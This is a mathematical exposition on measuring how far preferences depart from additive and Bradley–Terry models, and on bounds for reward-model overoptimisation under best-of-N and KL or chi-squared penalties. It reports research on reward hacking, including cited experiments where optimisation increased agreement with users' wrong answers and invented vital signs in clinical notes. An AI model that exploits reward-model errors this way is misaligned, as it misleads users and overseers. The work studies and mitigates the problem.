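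The coefficient of AB in the formula for V is −1 on every grid, so it doesn't indicate the distance. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) make the same point about fitted models in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Parts of an effect can move between the main terms and the interaction term without changing any prediction, so the same function can appear to have quite different interactions. They define a pure interaction as the variation that no function of fewer variables can explain, which is the residual from the projection.

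A single option counts for less in the RMS distance than in the sup-norm distance. In the previous section's example of 100 flats, the uninhabitable flat raised the sup-norm distance to 10, but the RMS distance is 3.6. The nearest function in the RMS norm underrates the flats with exactly one attribute at the bottom level by 3.6 instead of 10, and overrates the uninhabitable flat by 32.4.

### More attributes, and the share of variance due to interactions

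The same formula works for any number of attributes if they are independent under the sampling distribution. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2023) gives the closest additive function in mean square as the overall mean plus the main effect of each attribute. Six attributes with ten levels each require 60 conditional means, compared with the two million inequalities in the linear programme for the sup-norm. The analyst can approximate the means from a sample of options.

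If the attributes are dependent, subtracting the column means can make the row means nonzero again. Lengerich and colleagues repeat the subtraction until every weighted mean is zero, and they report that most of the change happens in the first few passes. With three or more dependent attributes, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe the components as only hierarchically orthogonal, meaning that an interaction between two attributes is orthogonal to functions of either one but not necessarily to functions of a third. The main effects then need not add up to the nearest additive function, but least squares on the level indicators still finds that function.

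When the attributes are independent, the variance of V is the sum of the variance of the main effects and the variance of the interactions. The interaction variance is the squared structural distance, so dividing it by the total variance gives the share that no additive function can explain. In the 10-by-10 example, the main effects account for 0.0288 of the total variance of 0.0369, and the interaction accounts for the other 0.0081, or 22%. The standard name for such shares is Sobol indices (*ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*, 2011).

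A share of variance doesn't change when V is multiplied by a constant, so it is convenient for comparing problems with different units, but it does change when the scale is stretched unevenly. If V is size times quality and both take the levels 1, 2 and 3 equally often, interactions account for 1/13 (about 8%) of the variance of V but none of the variance of log V.

Anyone who can evaluate V can bound the interactions' share of the variance without computing main effects. For each attribute, this involves drawing options at random, redrawing only that attribute, and taking half the average squared change in V. The sum of these figures over all attributes, divided by the variance of V, is what Hoyt and Owen call the *mean dimension*. They show that if it is at most 1 + ε, interactions account for at most a share ε of the variance. In the example, each attribute contributes 0.0225, so the mean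 dimension is 0.045/0.0369, or 1.22, and the bound is 22%. This bound is exact because there are only two attributes. With more attributes it can be loose, because it counts an interaction among k attributes k − 1 times.

Hoyt and Owen also prove that some functions become almost additive as the number of attributes grows. One example is an option whose value falls in proportion to its straight-line distance from an ideal option. If there are 25 attributes, and deviations from the ideal are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, Hoyt and Owen's bound implies that interactions account for at most about 1% of the variance. But if value follows a bell curve around the ideal, interactions can account for nearly all of the variance. Having many attributes therefore does not guarantee that an additive model is close, even on average.

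### HodgeRank: scores and circulation

The Bradley–Terry assumption is about pairs, so the distance from it is an average over pairs. Let ℓ(x, y) be the log-odds that people prefer x to y, so ℓ(y, x) = −ℓ(x, y). The assumption holds if ℓ(x, y) = s(x) − s(y) for some scores s. Tables of score differences form a linear subspace, as additive functions do, so the closest table to ℓ is again its projection.

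Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed this projection into a method known as HodgeRank. They treat options as the nodes of a network and each compared pair as a link, with the strength of the preference flowing along it. When log-odds measure that strength, the method finds the scores that minimise

Σ w(x, y) [s(x) − s(y) − ℓ(x, y)]²

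over all the compared pairs, where w(x, y) is the number of times that people compared the pair. Finding the scores means solving one linear system with an equation per option.

The scores explain one part of the flow, which always runs between higher and lower scores. The residual has no net flow into or out of any option, so it can only circulate around cycles. Jiang and colleagues split the residual into circulation around triangles and circulation around longer loops. The longer loops matter only when some comparisons are missing. If people have compared every pair, log-odds that sum to zero around every triangle also sum to zero around every longer loop.

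When the data cover every pair with equal weight, an option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting its comparison with itself as zero. This is the ANOVA calculation again, applied to the table of log-odds. The mean of the whole table is zero, and each column mean is the negative of the matching row mean, so adding a row mean and a column mean gives the difference between two options' scores.

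The projection also works with other measures of preference strength. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that the split does not depend on a particular link function once each pair has a number. But the analyst has to choose how to get that number, and the choice can matter a lot. Jiang and colleagues applied HodgeRank to Netflix ratings of six films, and they report the circulating part as a share of the total squared flow. It was 0.30 when they measured a pair by the share of viewers preferring one film minus the share preferring the other, and 0.77 when they used the average difference in stars. (They also report 1.15 for a measure based on ratios of ratings. An orthogonal projection can't leave more than it started with, so all three figures need caution.)

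HodgeRank can also show where the scores are unreliable. In the Netflix data, the circulation was larger than the score gap on only two triangles, and both included *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films also differed between ranking methods.

### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the circulation into a single number. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes one score per answer. For a given prompt, draw three answers independently from the same distribution and add the log-odds around the triangle:

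curl = ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃) + ℓ(y₃, y₁)

The *triangle-curl* is the average of the squared curl over random prompts and triples. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, except in cases with probability zero. Wills and colleagues use it to bound how far DPO's training loss must stay above its minimum.

The nearest score for an answer is its average log-odds against a random opponent. The squared distance to the nearest score model is one third of the triangle-curl. The proof uses the residual R, the part of the log-odds that the nearest scores don't explain. Score differences cancel around a triangle, so the log-odds around it sum to R(y₁, y₂) + R(y₂, y₃) + R(y₃, y₁). The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum, which expands into three squared terms and some cross terms. The factors in a cross term such as R(y₁, y₂) R(y₂, y₃) share only y₂. With y₂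 fixed, they are independent and each averages zero, because R averages zero against a random opponent. The cross terms therefore average zero, and each of the three squared terms averages to the squared distance.

A three-option cycle is an easy check. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with log-odds c, and all three options are equally likely. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, in which case the curl is 3c or −3c. The curl is zero whenever an option repeats, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 9c² = 2c². By symmetry, the nearest scores are all equal, so the residual is the full log-odds. Two independent draws differ with probability 2/3, so the squared distance is 2c²/3, one third of the triangle-curl.

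The one-third rule relies on independent draws, which can pick the same option twice. If the draws must pick different options, the averages in this example become 9c² and c², and the ratio is one ninth. With many options, repeats are rare, so both ways of drawing give nearly the same ratio.

Preferences can have a positive triangle-curl without forming a cycle. In the earlier case where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time, the RMS distance is about 0.30. The closest-fitting scores are spaced 0.73 apart, the same spacing that minimised the largest error.

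The same argument works for additivity, with rectangles in place of triangles. If we draw two levels of each attribute independently and take the alternating sum of V over the four corners, the expected square of that sum is four times the squared distance to the nearest additive function. In the 10-by-10 example, this is 4 × 0.0081 = 0.0324. The average over random rectangles always determines the squared distance exactly, whereas the sup-norm distance sometimes requires longer closed paths, as in the 3-by-3 table in the previous section.

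Log-odds are infinite when people are unanimous, so Wills and colleagues have to assume that the squared log-odds have a finite average. This rules out pairs that people always decide the same way, so the theory does not cover the buyer who always chose car 2 over car 4.

A distance of zero also doesn't show that the scores measure what people value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who partly judge by default, for example by favouring concise answers or familiar formats. Choices shaped by such a habit can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The scores then include the habit's effect, and they can rank an answer above one that the same people would prefer on reflection.

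### The distance depends on the sampling distribution

The nearest Bradley–Terry scores and the distance both depend on how often each option is drawn. In the three-option cycle, suppose A now makes up half of the draws, and B and C a quarter each. C usually beats A and B usually loses to A, so C's average against a random opponent rises to c/4 and B's falls to −c/4, while A's stays at zero. The nearest model now ranks C first and B last, although no preference has changed. The squared distance falls from 0.67c² to 0.56c².

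Even a general-purpose split of preferences depends on a choice of distribution. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences between a language model's answers into a Bradley–Terry part and a cyclic part. To make the split unique, it requires the cyclic part to average zero for each answer under a uniform distribution over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the answers. A different distribution would generally give a different split.

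The 10-by-10 example changes even more if the top level of each attribute is drawn with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10. The two attributes are still independent, and the other nine levels of each share the remaining probability equally. Ordinary and double-top options then each make up a quarter of the draws, and single-top options make up half.

| | All options equally likely | Top levels half the time |
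|---|---|---|
| Score of an ordinary option | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Score of a single-top option | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Score of the double-top option | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| RMS distance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance due to interaction | 22% | 100% |

Under the new distribution, all rows and columns have the same mean, so there are no main effects and the nearest additive function is constant. The RMS distance has nearly tripled. Lengerich and colleagues conclude from similar cases that effects have meaning only together with a data distribution. The same is true of this distance, so a reported RMS figure can't be interpreted without the sampling distribution.

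For two attributes on a finite grid, the sup-norm distance is the largest RMS distance that any sampling distribution can produce. The RMS distance can't be larger because an RMS error never exceeds the largest error. The two distances are equal when options are drawn only from the closed path with the largest alternating average, with equal weight on each point. The size of that average equals the sup-norm distance, and subtracting any additive function from V leaves the average unchanged. Since an average of signed errors can't exceed their RMS value, every additive function has an RMS error at least as large as the sup-norm distance under this distribution.

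## What a small average error implies once the model is optimised

In the 10-by-10 example, the additive function with the smallest expected squared error has an RMS error of only 0.09. But it gives its highest score to the double-top option, which is worth nothing, so a system that optimises it makes the worst possible choice and loses 0.5, the whole range of V.

The fit fails because it gives the double-top option a bonus for each attribute, although this is the one option where the bonuses don't apply. Nine of the ten options with the first attribute at its top level are worth 0.5, so the fit scores that level 0.4 above the others. It does the same for the second attribute.

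Larger grids shrink the average error but not the loss. On an m-by-m grid, each bonus is 0.5 − 1/m, so the double-top option ranks first on every grid larger than 2 by 2, and the loss is always 0.5. To bound the loss, we therefore need to know not only that the RMS error is small but also how far optimisation moves the choices away from the sampling distribution.

### The change-of-measure bound

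Let μ be the sampling distribution and π a policy. The *density ratio* π(x)/μ(x) is the number of times more often the policy selects x than the sampling distribution draws it. If h = V − f is the model's error, the policy's mean absolute error is

Σ π(x) |h(x)| = Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · |h(x)|

The right-hand side is the average of a product under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the RMS value of one factor times the RMS value of the other. Writing ε for the RMS error, we get

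mean error under π ≤ ε √C(π), where C(π) = Σ π(x)²/μ(x).

C(π) equals 1 plus the *chi-squared divergence* of π from μ, which is the average under μ of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. So C(π) is 1 if the policy matches the sampling distribution, and it grows as the policy concentrates on options that the sampling distribution rarely draws. A small C(π) means the sampling distribution has good *coverage* of the policy. If the policy selects an option that the sampling distribution never draws, C(π) is infinite and the bound is useless.

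A policy that always picks the double-top option has a density ratio of 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so C(π) is 100. The bound on its error is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, and the true error is 0.81. On an m-by-m grid, √C(π) is m and the RMS error is (1 − 1/m)/m, so the bound is 1 − 1/m. The loss doesn't shrink as m grows because coverage worsens as fast as the average error improves.

To turn this into a bound on lost value, take any policy π* that the developer would like to match, called the *comparator*, and let π̂ be the policy that the system ends up with. Then

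V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − f(π*)] + [f(π*) − f(π̂)] + [f(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive if π̂ has the highest mean score in a set of policies that includes π*. The other two brackets are mean errors, so

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε √C(π*) + ε √C(π̂)

This bound has the same form as the 2e bound for the sup-norm, but each e is now an RMS error multiplied by a coverage term. (As before, a constant error is harmless. Subtracting the average error first replaces ε by the standard deviation of the error and C by C − 1.)

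If the comparator picks uniformly among the 18 good options, C(π*) is 100/18, or about 5.6, and its term is 0.21. The term for the policy that picks the double-top option is 0.9, which alone exceeds the range of V. An analyst can choose a comparator that the sampling distribution covers well, but π̂ comes from a search for high scores and may favour options that the distribution rarely samples. The bound is therefore useful only if something limits C(π̂).

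### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N* sampling draws N options from the sampling distribution μ and keeps the one that the model scores highest. It can select x only if x is among the N draws, which has probability at most N μ(x), so the density ratio is at most N. C(π), the policy's average of that ratio, is therefore also at most N, and the mean error is at most ε√N.

The same argument covers a small menu of N options drawn at random from the sampling distribution. The actual best option on the menu and the option the model prefers both have density ratios of at most N, so the expected decision loss is at most 2ε√N. A small average error therefore keeps the expected loss small when someone chooses among a few typical options.

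In the 10-by-10 example with uniform draws, best-of-N returns the double-top option if it appears among the draws. Otherwise, it returns a single-top option if one appears. The probability that no draw is the double-top option is 0.99^N, and the probability that every draw is ordinary is 0.81^N. The expected true value is therefore

0.5 (0.99^N − 0.81^N)

| N | Mean score under the model | Mean true value | Bound on the mean error |
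|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

(The bound stops at 0.90 because no density ratio on 100 equally likely options can exceed 100.)

At first, extra draws help because they make a good option more likely to appear. The true value peaks at N = 15, then falls towards zero as the double-top option turns up more often. The model's score keeps rising throughout, so it does not reveal the decline. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation or reward hacking.

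A smaller average error extends the range over which optimisation helps. On a 100-by-100 grid, the true value peaks at 0.48 near N = 265 draws and drops to 0.18 at 10,000 draws, and it still eventually falls to zero.

### How good best-of-N can be

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory for language models. The sampling distribution is a base model's distribution over responses to one fixed prompt. A reward model f approximates the true reward V, with RMS error ε under the base model. Both f and V lie between 0 and a known maximum R. An algorithm can draw responses from the base model and look up their probabilities and scores, but it never observes V.

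Their first result limits every algorithm of this kind. For any algorithm and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model permits, there is a problem in which the algorithm falls short of some comparator with C(π*) ≤ C by at least

¼ ε √C

So the comparator's term in the regret bound is unavoidable up to a constant factor. The question is whether an algorithm can avoid the other term.

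Best-of-N can't do so completely. If N is large enough relative to C(π*), Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall, up to constant factors, by

R · C(π*) · log(R/ε) / N + ε √N

The first term is the risk that N draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's choices, and it falls as N grows. The second term is the change-of-measure bound, which rises with N. At the best N, the guaranteed maximum shortfall scales as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, compared with ε for the ideal. Making the reward model's RMS error 1,000 times smaller would therefore make this maximum only about 100 times smaller.

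This is a real weakness of best-of-N, because they also prove matching lower bounds. For any N, there are problems with a well-covered comparator in which best-of-N loses on the order of ε√N, and others in which it loses on the order of ε^(2/3). (Both statements ignore logarithmic factors and assume that the loss stays within the reward's range.)

One construction needs only three responses. Take N = 100 and ε = 0.05. The base model gives a bad response with probability 1/200. This response is worth 0.5, but the reward model scores it at 1, just above a good response that is truly worth 1. The third response is worth nothing. The bad response adds only 0.25/200 = 0.00125 to the expected squared error, half of the permitted ε² = 0.0025. But it appears among 100 draws 39% of the time, and best-of-N then always picks it. The average loss is at least 0.2. A developer who checked the reward model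 on 100 sampled responses would have a 61% chance of missing the bad response.

Best-of-N does better if the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not just its average. If N is about that largest ratio times a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is again proportional to ε, up to logarithms. The largest ratio is often too large for long, open-ended responses, but it can be small when every answer is either right or wrong. A comparator that gives only correct answers, in proportion to their probability under the base model, has the same density ratio on all of them, so the average and largest ratios are equal.

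*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that stays finite as N grows, but it depends on the sup-norm of the reward model's error. The two results are compatible because a small maximum error limits the harm from further draws, whereas a small RMS error still allows a large error on a rare response, which further draws will eventually include.

### Penalties that limit the density ratio

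Best-of-N uses one number, N, both to search for good options and to limit how far the search goes. Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximises

f(π) − (β/2) × (chi-squared divergence of π from μ)

The solution gives an option no probability if its score is below a cut-off λ, and otherwise a density ratio proportional to its score above the cut-off:

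π(x) = μ(x) · max(0, (f(x) − λ)/β)

To sample from it approximately, the algorithm draws N responses and finds the λ that makes their average density ratio equal to 1. It then goes through the draws, accepting each with probability proportional to its density ratio, and stops at the first acceptance.

The penalty removes the dangerous term from the regret bound. Because π̂ maximises the penalised score, comparing it with π* gives

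V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε √C(π*) + (β/2) C(π*) + [ε √C(π̂) − (β/2) C(π̂)]

The bracket can't exceed ε²/(2β), however large C(π̂) becomes, because the penalty eventually outgrows the error. Setting β to ε/√C(π*) gives a total bound of 2ε√C(π*), which matches the unavoidable minimum up to a constant factor. The sampled version has a guarantee of the same order once N is large enough, and drawing more responses doesn't weaken it. The developer has to choose β without knowing ε or C(π*), but a poor choice only weakens the guarantee and doesn't make a larger N dangerous.

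In the 10-by-10 example, with the uniform choice among good options as the comparator, this rule sets β to about 0.038. The resulting policy picks a good option 85% of the time and earns 0.42. This is 0.08 less than the comparator earns, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.42.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler limit. Its policy samples from the top 1/M of the base model's responses, as ranked by the reward model. In practice, the policy draws N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M. The density ratio never exceeds M however large N is, so the mean error is at most ε√M.

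They also criticise squared error because it changes when every score is rescaled, much as Skalse and colleagues objected to Euclidean distance. And they point out that the chi-squared divergence comes into the theory only because it is the natural partner of squared error. The Cauchy–Schwarz step makes this clear, since another measure of error would need another measure of coverage. (For win rates instead of mean values, they prove that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.)

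RLHF normally uses a different penalty, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average under π of log(π(x)/μ(x)). Because of the logarithm, it grows much more slowly with the density ratio than the chi-squared divergence does. For a policy that always chooses the double-top option, the KL divergence is 4.6 on a 10-by-10 grid and 9.2 on a 100-by-100 grid, while the chi-squared divergence is 99 on the first and 9,999 on the second. As the grid grows, the RMS error shrinks much faster than the KL divergence rises, so their product tends to zero while the error on the double-top option approaches 1. The change-of-measure bound therefore fails if we replace chi-squared with KL.

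The KL penalty also does badly in the example for the more specific reason that it keeps the two attributes independent. The policy that maximises the mean score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each option's sampling probability by a factor proportional to e^(f(x)/β). Since f is a sum over the two attributes, this factor is a product of one term for each, which preserves their independence. If each attribute is at the top level with probability q, exactly one of them is at the top with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. Therefore no KL penalty, however well tuned, can achieve more than 0.25.

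| Limit on optimisation | Best setting | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β ≈ 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-N | N = 15 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Cap on the density ratio | M ≈ 5.3 | 0.47 |

Finding these best settings requires knowing V, and the methods could rank differently in another problem. All four methods gain nothing once the limit is loose enough. Huang and colleagues state a more general result, from earlier work by some of them, that in some problems no choice of β gives a KL penalty the guarantee that a chi-squared penalty provides.

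### Experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and their chi-squared method on school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used base models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with four reward models. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly sampled from them.

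The table gives the change in accuracy for Mistral-7B as a percentage of the base model's accuracy. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and the chi-squared method used its best β within the same budget.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12 | +4 | −20 | +10 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22 | +25 | +47 | +46 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58 | +57 | +133 | +130 |
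| ARMO-RM | +64 | +53 | +102 | +91 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N produced worse answers than the base model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with N and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, as in the 10-by-10 example. The chi-squared method avoided this decline. With ARMO-RM, however, best-of-N did better even at 8,192 draws, and the chi-squared penalty only made results worse.

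For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that each reward model gave to correct and incorrect responses from Gemma-2-2B. Under ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring incorrect response scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-N sampling with a large N would always lead to a correct answer. The outcome depended on the error among the top-scoring responses, which an average over all responses doesn't reveal.

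These experiments support the basic point that best-of-N with a weak reward model can get worse as N grows, but they aren't a strong test of the claim that best-of-N is suboptimal. With right-or-wrong rewards, the theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal for a suitable N, and Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when they tuned N. Sriraman and Block read the results as mostly favouring tuned best-of-N, in either accuracy or the number of draws needed. A preliminary test on open-ended questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) was too noisy to separate the methods.

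### Heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties

A KL penalty limits the damage if very large errors are rare enough. For example, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the sampling distribution, a policy with KL divergence K from that distribution can raise the mean error by at most σ√(2K). A similar guarantee holds for bounded errors, but it depends on their range, as in the sup-norm bounds, rather than on their RMS value.

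*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without such limits. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if a model's score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

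Suppose, for example, that the model overrates responses by more than t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The RMS error is then about 1.7. A new policy behaves like the base policy, except that once in 100,000 responses it picks one that the model overrates by more than a million. This raises the mean score by at least 10 but hardly improves the true value, because the rest of its responses are unchanged. Such overrated responses have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸ under the base policy, but the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003, because the divergence weights the logarithm of the density ratio by the 1/100,000 probability of picking one.

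A chi-squared penalty would rule this policy out, because its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. The change-of-measure bound implies that any policy with a mean error of 10 must have C(π) of at least (10/1.7)², or about 33. But if the tail is so heavy that the RMS error is infinite, the chi-squared penalty no longer gives this protection either.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They say that real reward models seem to violate independence, so the theorem doesn't show that KL penalties are safe in practice.

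They examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so did scores from a smaller model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best result was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by over 13 units and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. This evidence suggests light tails, but the models are old and small by 2026 standards, and scores are only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

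Even with heavy tails, training may not find the harmful low-KL policies, and capping the reward limits the size of the loss. But a cap doesn't make the model's top choice a good one. In the 10-by-10 example, every score is bounded, and a weak KL penalty still leads to the double-top option.

### Collecting labels where the optimised policy will go

Developers can also improve coverage from the other side, by changing the sampling distribution. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, take this approach for training with a KL penalty. A developer has a cheap automated judge, corrects it using a small number of expert labels, and then trains a language model against the corrected judge f. Their bound on the loss, measured by true value minus the KL penalty, is

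(coverage factor × variance of the error V − f) / (2β)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the variance is an average over ρ, the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled outputs. The coverage factor is the largest density ratio, relative to ρ, of any policy that would result from optimising a blend of f and V.

The error appears squared because the trained policy maximises its own penalised objective, so small errors in f have only a second-order effect on the result. The problem remains with KL penalties because the coverage factor can be huge. If ρ is the base model and the judge overrates rare outputs, the trained policy may produce those outputs thousands of times more often than ρ does.

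Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose ρ to make the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible. They consider all the policies that could result if the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores. Their *envelope distribution* samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They acknowledge that developers usually can't verify that the true reward is that close to the judge's scores.

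One test of the method used questions where a user had already voiced a wrong answer, and a judge that favoured agreeing with the user. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers still left the error rate above 33%, because most of the labels went to correct answers, where the judge needed no correction. With 256 labels from the envelope distribution, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

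A second experiment trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The automated judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a plausible blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the share rose to 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the base model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope distribution. A stronger language model, not physicians, supplied the labels and final quality ratings, so the experiment is evidence that the method brought the judge closer to that model, but only indirect evidence that the notes were better.

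## Rank disagreement: distances that use only the order of options

Stretching the scale of V changes the largest error and the average squared error, even if it leaves the order of the options unchanged. A distance that uses only the order avoids this, so it treats size times quality and its logarithm as identical. It suits data in which people say which option they prefer but not by how much. But reversing a trivial preference counts as much as reversing an important one.

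### Kendall's distance

The statistician Maurice Kendall compared two rankings by counting the pairs of options that they place in opposite order. This count is now known as *Kendall's distance*. Two rankings of n options without ties can disagree on at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing the count by that number gives the share of pairs on which they disagree.

The general definition also has to handle ties and options that come up more often than others. Let φ_V(x, y) be 1 if V(x) is greater than V(y), ½ if they are equal and 0 if V(x) is smaller, and define φ_f in the same way for a model f. Draw x and y independently from the sampling distribution μ. The rank distance is

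δ(V, f) = E |φ_V(x, y) − φ_f(x, y)|

A reversed pair counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two functions counts as ½. Sriraman and Block call this quantity the pairwise win-rate error. Developers of reward models usually report its complement, *accuracy*, the share of test pairs where the model gives the higher score to the option people preferred.

In the 10-by-10 example, the additive function with the smallest squared error ranks the double-top option first, although the 18 single-top options are better and the 81 ordinary options are worth the same. It orders every other pair correctly. Out of 4,950 pairs, it reverses 18 and breaks 81 ties, so its rank distance is (18 + 81/2)/4,950, or about 1.2%. A developer would call this model nearly 99% accurate, yet its top choice has a loss of 0.5. On a 100-by-100 grid, the rank distance falls to about 0.01%, but the loss is still 0.5.

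The sampling distribution matters as much here as it did for the RMS distance. If each attribute is at its top level half the time, the double-top option makes up a quarter of the draws, and the rank distance of the same function rises to 31%.

### Orders that an additive function can represent

The structural distance is now the smallest δ(V, f) over all f in the class. Apart from the half-counts for ties, it is the smallest share of pairs we would have to reverse to turn V's order into one that the class can represent. It is zero if the class contains a function that orders the options as V does, even if their values differ.

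For additive functions, *cancellation conditions* determine when this is possible. The 10-by-10 example violates the simplest one, which requires that the preference between two levels of one attribute not depend on the level of the other.

This condition alone is not enough. It holds in the following table of values, because a higher level of either attribute is always better.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
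|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a = 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| a = 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

(1, 2) is preferred to (2, 1), (2, 3) to (3, 2), and (3, 1) to (1, 3). If an additive function u(x) + v(y) represented all three preferences, the total score of the three preferred options would exceed that of the other three. Both totals equal u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3), so no additive function can represent all three preferences.

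The general condition extends this argument to longer lists of comparisons in which the first option is always at least as good as the second. If every level of every attribute appears as often among the first options as among the second, the totals cancel, so an additive function can agree with the list only if every comparison is a tie. With finitely many options, an order has an additive representation exactly when no list with these matching counts contains a strict preference. The harder direction, that this condition guarantees a representation, follows from the theory of linear inequalities. Each comparison is an inequality in the unknown level values. If the inequalities have no common solution, adding some of them, perhaps with repeats, gives a contradiction, and the corresponding comparisons form a list that violates the condition.

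These lists serve the same purpose as closed paths did for the sup-norm. They are far too numerous to check separately, but a linear programme can test them all at once by searching for level values that produce the required order.

In the 3-by-3 table, reversing one pair is enough. If (2, 1) moves above (1, 2), the level values 0, 6, 8 for the first attribute and 0, 4, 7 for the second represent the new order. The structural distance is therefore one pair in 36, or 2.8%.

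### Why the fewest reversals are hard to find

When the structural assumption is that each option has one score, majority preferences can violate it by forming cycles, and the task is to find the order that contradicts the fewest of those preferences. This is easy for a single three-option cycle, because reversing any one of its preferences leaves a consistent order. The general problem, which voting theorists call Kemeny's rule and computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem, is NP-hard even when every pair has a majority preference. This means that no known method is fast in all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, whereas computing HodgeRank's squared distance for them only requires solving a system of twenty linear equations.

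Cycles that have no pair in common each need at least one reversal, so the number of such cycles is a lower bound on the minimum number of reversals. This bound can be far below that minimum. If coin tosses decided every preference among a very large number of options, even the best order would contradict almost half of the pairs, but there can be at most a third as many of these cycles as pairs, because each cycle uses at least three pairs.

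When the scores are restricted to additive or linear functions, it is easy to test whether some weights satisfy every inequality, but finding weights that satisfy as many as possible is still NP-hard in general.

### In the example, the nearest order makes the worst choice

The 10-by-10 example is symmetric enough that we can find the nearest additive order by hand. For any lower level b of the second attribute, ten pairs of options differ only in whether that attribute is at its top level or at b, one pair for each level of the first attribute. The option with the top level is truly better in nine of these pairs and worse in the tenth, where the first attribute is also at its top level. An additive function must order all ten pairs the same way, so it reverses the fewest by ranking the top level above b, which gets only the tenth pair wrong. The same is true for each of the 18 lower levels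 of the two attributes, so the nearest additive order has 18 reversals.

A function that puts both top levels above all the others also ranks the double-top option above the 81 ordinary ones, breaking its tie with each. It could preserve some of those ties only by demoting a top level, which adds more disagreement than it removes. The minimum disagreement is therefore 58.5 out of 4,950, which the squared-error fit achieves.

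So every additive function with the smallest rank distance ranks the double-top option first and loses 0.5 on the full menu. The function that gives 0.5 to one top level and −0.1 to the other loses nothing on the full menu, but its rank distance is 16.5% because it ranks nine of the good options below all the ordinary ones.

### What zero distance guarantees

If the rank distance is zero and the sampling distribution covers every option, the model and V order all the options identically. A system that optimises the model then picks a best option from every menu. Likewise, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

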